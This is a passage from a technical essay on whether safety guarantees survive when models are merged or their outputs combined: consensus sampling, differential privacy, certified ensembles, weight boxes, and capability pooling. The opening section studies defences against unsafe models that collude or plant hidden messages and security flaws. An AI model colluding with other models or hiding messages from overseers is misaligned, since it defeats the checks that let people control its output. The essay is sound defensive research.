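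Cui and colleagues nevertheless report large gains in safety. They simulated groups of safe and unsafe models, with probabilities based on Qwen models' outputs for harmful requests, and ran each test 8,000 times. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs in which a safe model wrote the returned response, so abstentions lower it. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of runs in which an unsafe model wrote the response.

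| Setting | Ordinary method: safe model | Ordinary method: unsafe model | Ordinary method: abstains | New method: safe model | New method: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new method returned far more responses from safe models, but it also returned more from unsafe ones in all three settings, and about twice as many in two of them. Whether it counts as safer depends on how bad it is to give no answer. An abstention rate of 72% would make a system unusable for most everyday questions, but when the risk is a hidden message or a planted security flaw, giving no answer is clearly better than giving a harmful one.

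Neither column measures harm directly. An unsafe model can write a harmless response, and consensus sampling accepts responses that other models were also likely to write, regardless of which model wrote them. A better test would count how often each method returned responses known to be harmful.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds a feedback step. If someone later finds that a response was harmful, the system stops using the model that gave it the highest probability for similar prompts. In the simulations, this step picked out unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. The step depends on someone recognising the harm afterwards, which may be impossible for the hidden messages and planted flaws that Kalai and colleagues had in mind.

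## Guarantees for merged weights and averaged scores

Consensus sampling compares the probabilities that several models give to the same response. A merged model is a single set of weights, so it has no separate probabilities to compare and does not inherit the guarantee of consensus sampling. Averaging does preserve some other formal properties, but so far these guarantee little about refusals in a large language model.

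### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records, and a patient wants to know whether anyone could tell from the model that their record was included. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone could learn. It requires the training process to be random, so that the same data can lead to different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

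P(model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained on D′ is in S) + δ.

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. With a budget of 4, changing one record can make any outcome at most about 55 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the weights at each training step and then adding random noise.

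Merging cannot undo the guarantee, as long as a fixed rule turns the privately trained model into the new one without using the private data again. For any set T of possible new models, let S be the set of original models that the rule turns into members of T. The new model is in T exactly when the original is in S, so the inequality for S also holds for T, with the same ε and δ. This is true of averaging, TIES or any other fixed rule, even if the resulting model works badly. For example, the average of the two swapped-units networks has every weight at zero, so it reveals nothing about anyone's data, but it also never refuses a request.

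With several parents, the budget depends on whether one record could have influenced more than one of them. If the parents' datasets are disjoint, changing a record affects only one parent, so the merged model's budget is the largest of the parents' budgets. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, prove this for their own training method. If the parents share data but use independent noise, the budgets add up. With δ at zero, the probability of getting a particular pair of parents is the product of two probabilities, and changing one record can multiply that product by up to

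e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Two parents with budgets of 4 therefore produce a merged model with a budget of 4 if their data are disjoint and 8 if they share data. A budget of 8 allows a factor of nearly 3,000, compared with 55 for a budget of 4.

The average of two parents' weights can reveal as much as the parents would separately. Suppose one parent's only weight is 0 or 1 and the other's is 0 or 10. Their average is 0, 0.5, 5 or 5.5, and each value reveals both parents' weights. Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) prove in *Differentially Private Model Merging* that no limit below the sum of the parents' privacy budgets holds for every pair of training methods. They measure privacy with Rényi differential privacy, a related definition whose budgets can simply be added over training steps.

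The limit on privacy loss can be lower when we know how the parents were trained. For two parents trained with the same settings and independent noise, Yin and colleagues calculate the merged model's Rényi budget by dividing one parent's budget by w² + (1 − w)², where w is the first parent's share. Equal shares still double the budget, but shares of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply it by only 1.22. The formula assumes that training uses the whole dataset at every step, and they leave the more usual training on random batches to future work.

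Picking one parent at random and publishing only that one stays within the largest of the parents' budgets, even if the parents share data. Per-response mixing lacks this advantage because it picks a parent again for every response, so a user who sends many prompts sees output from all the parents.

The guarantee covers only the records used in private training. If the starting model memorised a phone number from its own training data, private fine-tuning does not protect it. A developer who tunes the merging coefficients on the private records uses those records again, which uses up more of the privacy budget.

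A private merge may not be very accurate. Liu and colleagues privately trained eight classifiers, one per task, from each of several starting models, with a privacy budget of 4. They then merged each set of eight. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks. The last column shows results for their own training method, which keeps each parent close to the starting model and makes the parent less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

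| Starting model | Separate parents | Simple average | TIES | TIES with their training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (images) | 79.7 | 46.0 | 57.5 | 62.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 85.5 | 51.6 | 58.1 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large (text) | 80.6 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Averaging eight specialists dilutes each one even without noise, so privacy is not the only cause of these losses. But Liu and colleagues found that tighter privacy budgets left the parents further from the starting model and more sensitive to weight changes, both of which make merging harder.

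### One decision by several classifiers

A developer might filter out harmful requests by averaging the scores of several classifiers. Some classifiers come with a proof that small changes to an input cannot change its label, and this kind of guarantee can carry over to the average.

A classifier's margin m on a given input is the score of its chosen label minus the score of the runner-up. Let L be a proven limit on the classifier's sensitivity, so that moving the input by a distance r reduces the chosen label's lead over any other label by at most Lr. The label cannot change as long as r is less than m/L, which is called the *certified radius*.

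Now suppose two classifiers choose the same label, and we average their scores with shares w and 1 − w. The label's lead over any rival is at least wm₁ + (1 − w)m₂, and it shrinks by at most wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂ per unit of distance. The average therefore has a certified radius of at least

R = [wm₁ + (1 − w)m₂] / [wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂].

Let r be the smaller of m₁/L₁ and m₂/L₂. Then m₁ ≥ rL₁ and m₂ ≥ rL₂, so the numerator of R is at least r times its denominator, and R is at least r. Within radius r, both classifiers score the label above every rival, so their average does too.

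The average can have a larger certified radius than the weaker classifier. With margins of 2 and 1 and sensitivities of 1 and 2, the separate radii are 2 and 0.5, and equal shares give a radius of 1. But the result depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the second classifier's scores by ten lowers the average's radius to 0.57, even though the second classifier's own radius stays the same because its margin and sensitivity both grow tenfold. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) therefore puts the margins on a common scale before comparing models, and warns that equal shares may bring no improvement when there are few models to choose from. An average can also be more robust than the formula indicates if the classifiers are sensitive to different changes. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) gives precise conditions under which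 an ensemble of robust classifiers is more robust than any of its members.

The guarantee can survive even if one of the classifiers is not robust. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) mixes the probabilities of a robust classifier with those of a more accurate ordinary one. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the ordinary classifier can favor another label by at most 1. If the robust classifier has share w, the mixture keeps the robust classifier's label whenever that classifier's margin is above (1 − w)/w. With a share of 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. A robust margin of 0.65 exceeds it by 0.40, so the certified radius shrinks from 0.65/L to 0.40/L.

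Other ways of combining certified classifiers can break the guarantee. A *cascade* consults classifiers in a fixed order and uses the first one that has a certificate for the input. Suppose the first classifier has no certificate for a request, and the second certifies it as harmful. The first classifier might certify a slightly altered version of the request as harmless, and the cascade would switch to that label. The cascade's certificate would then be wrong even though both individual certificates are correct. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found that this happens in trained image classifiers as well as in theory.

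Mangal and colleagues prove that a vote avoids the problem if it certifies a label only when that label would still win with every uncertified classifier voting for its strongest rival. If three of five classifiers certify "harmful", one certifies "harmless" and one has no certificate, "harmful" wins by at least three votes to two. Voting can also certify more inputs than any single classifier. In their example, each of three classifiers is correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs. Two classifiers give correct certified votes on each of 75 inputs, so the vote is correct and certified on all 75.

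These guarantees don't extend easily to written responses. The proof for averaged scores needs both classifiers to choose the same label, but two safe language models may open their refusals with different words. Even if they agree on the first token, each new token changes the input for the next decision. A mixture can write an opening that one parent would never have written, as in the earlier example of parent B, and a certificate may not cover that opening because it covers only inputs near the original prompt. A margin also protects only the most probable token, but a system that samples sometimes picks another. Finally, two wordings of the same harmful request can be far apart by any measure that suits small changes to an image.

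A separate filter that labels a whole prompt or a finished response makes a single decision, so the result can apply to it. The certificate then shows that the label is stable under small changes, but the label may still be wrong.

### Certified boxes of weights

A proof can also cover many settings of a model's weights at once. Suppose someone proves that a model passes a test whenever each weight is between its own lower and upper limits. If every parent's weights are within these limits, the averaged weights are too, so the averaged model passes the test. This holds whatever the parents' shares in the average, even if the shares differ from one weight to the next.

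The argument works because a box is convex. For the same reason, no such proof could cover the two swapped-units networks. Any box that contains both also contains the network whose weights are all zero, which never refuses.

Adding task vectors at full strength can take a model outside the box. Suppose a weight has limits of 1 and 2, starts at 1.5, and is 1.8 in one parent and 1.9 in the other. Adding both changes to the starting value gives 2.2. The developer can restore the guarantee by moving the weight back to 2, but this weakens the new skills somewhat.

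Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute boxes like this so that developers can keep updating a model without losing what it has already learned. Their guarantee applies to any model in the box, however a developer produced it, although they did not study merging. To cover several tasks, they certify one box per task and keep the weights within the overlap of all the boxes.

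The proof tracks ranges of values through the network. In a network with one hidden unit and an input of 3, a first weight between 1 and 2 gives a hidden output between 3 and 6. A second weight between 0.5 and 1.5 then gives a final output between 1.5 and 9. A filter that refuses any input with an output above 1 therefore refuses this input for every pair of weights in the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues enlarge the box while trying to keep its worst-case accuracy above a threshold, then check the finished box.

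Researchers had earlier used similar interval calculations to verify Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are uncertain. InterContiNet, an earlier method for learning tasks in sequence, starts with a large box and shrinks it until the model is accurate enough everywhere inside. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' tests, its boxes often shrank to almost nothing, leaving the model little room to learn.

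These proofs have covered only small networks or small parts of larger ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified the last layer of the image model ResNet18 and a handwriting classifier with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. They also certified linear classifiers that detect hate speech or sentiment from the outputs of language models whose weights stayed fixed. Deeper networks are harder to certify because the ranges widen at every layer. If each of ten layers multiplies its input by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, the result can be from 0.35 to 2.6 times the input. With thirty layers, the range is 0.04 to 17. The calculation also overestimates the true ranges, which can make the certified limits on early layers so tight that those layers can hardly change.

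The guarantee is also limited to average accuracy on the kind of data used for the test, and a finite test set leaves some uncertainty. With 1,000 independent examples that played no part in choosing the box, 95% confidence requires a safety allowance of about four percentage points. An attacker's prompts would not be a random sample of such data. The parents must also be inside the box, which is unlikely unless their developers agreed on it before training.

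### Limits based on curvature

Without a certified box, a limit on curvature can give a weaker guarantee. Xia's theorem on merging error, applied to the margin between refusing and complying with one prompt, implies that an equal-share merge has a margin of at least

(m₁ + m₂)/2 − K‖d‖²/8,

where ‖d‖ is the distance between the parents' weights and K is the largest curvature on the line between them. Suppose both parents have margins of +3. If K‖d‖² is 16, the merged margin is at least +1, so the model refuses at least 73% of the time. If K‖d‖² is 40, the formula guarantees only a margin of −2, which is no reassurance.

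The theorem assumes that the output has second derivatives all along the line. Xia applied it to reasoning skills, not to refusals. To use it for safety, a developer would need a reliable upper bound on K for every harmful prompt. Even then, the result would cover only one choice between two tokens.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound, which does not depend on private training, on how much a specialist's error on its own task can rise after averaging. If the specialist is near a minimum of that error, the bound's main term is half the largest curvature times the squared distance from the specialist to the merged model. That distance can be large for a lone safety specialist. Suppose a developer averages it with four other specialists whose task vectors have the same length as its own and are perpendicular to its own and to one another. The merged model is then 89% as far from the safety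 specialist as the starting model is. For the same curvature, the main term is 80% of what it would be if the developer had undone the safety training completely, so the bound does little to rule out dilution.

### Pooled capabilities

A merge can also create a risk when it works as intended, if the parents' skills are harmless separately but dangerous together. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of risk. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities, plus rules under which some capabilities make others available. A system counts as safe if no chain of rules leads to a forbidden capability.

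The counterexample needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that a system with both u₁ and u₂ can also do f. One agent has only u₁ and another has only u₂, so each is safe alone, but together they can do f. For instance, one agent might be able to read private files but not send messages, while the other can send messages but not read the files. Together, they could leak the files.

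The failure can occur only if some rule has more than one requirement. If every rule had a single requirement, any chain leading to f would start from one capability, and the agent with that capability could have reached f alone. Spera acknowledges that similar failures were already known in logic and computer security, and presents the theorem as a formal account of them for AI agents.

The theorem is about unions, in which the combined system keeps everything each agent could do. Averaging weights does not form a union, because it can weaken a skill that only one parent has. An average that kept only the skills its parents share would be safe under Spera's definition, since removing capabilities never makes a forbidden one reachable.

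However, people usually merge models to keep as many of the parents' skills as possible. Like a union, a merge that kept both u₁ and u₂ could do something that neither parent could. The theorem covers only what a system can do, so it does not show whether the merged model would refuse.
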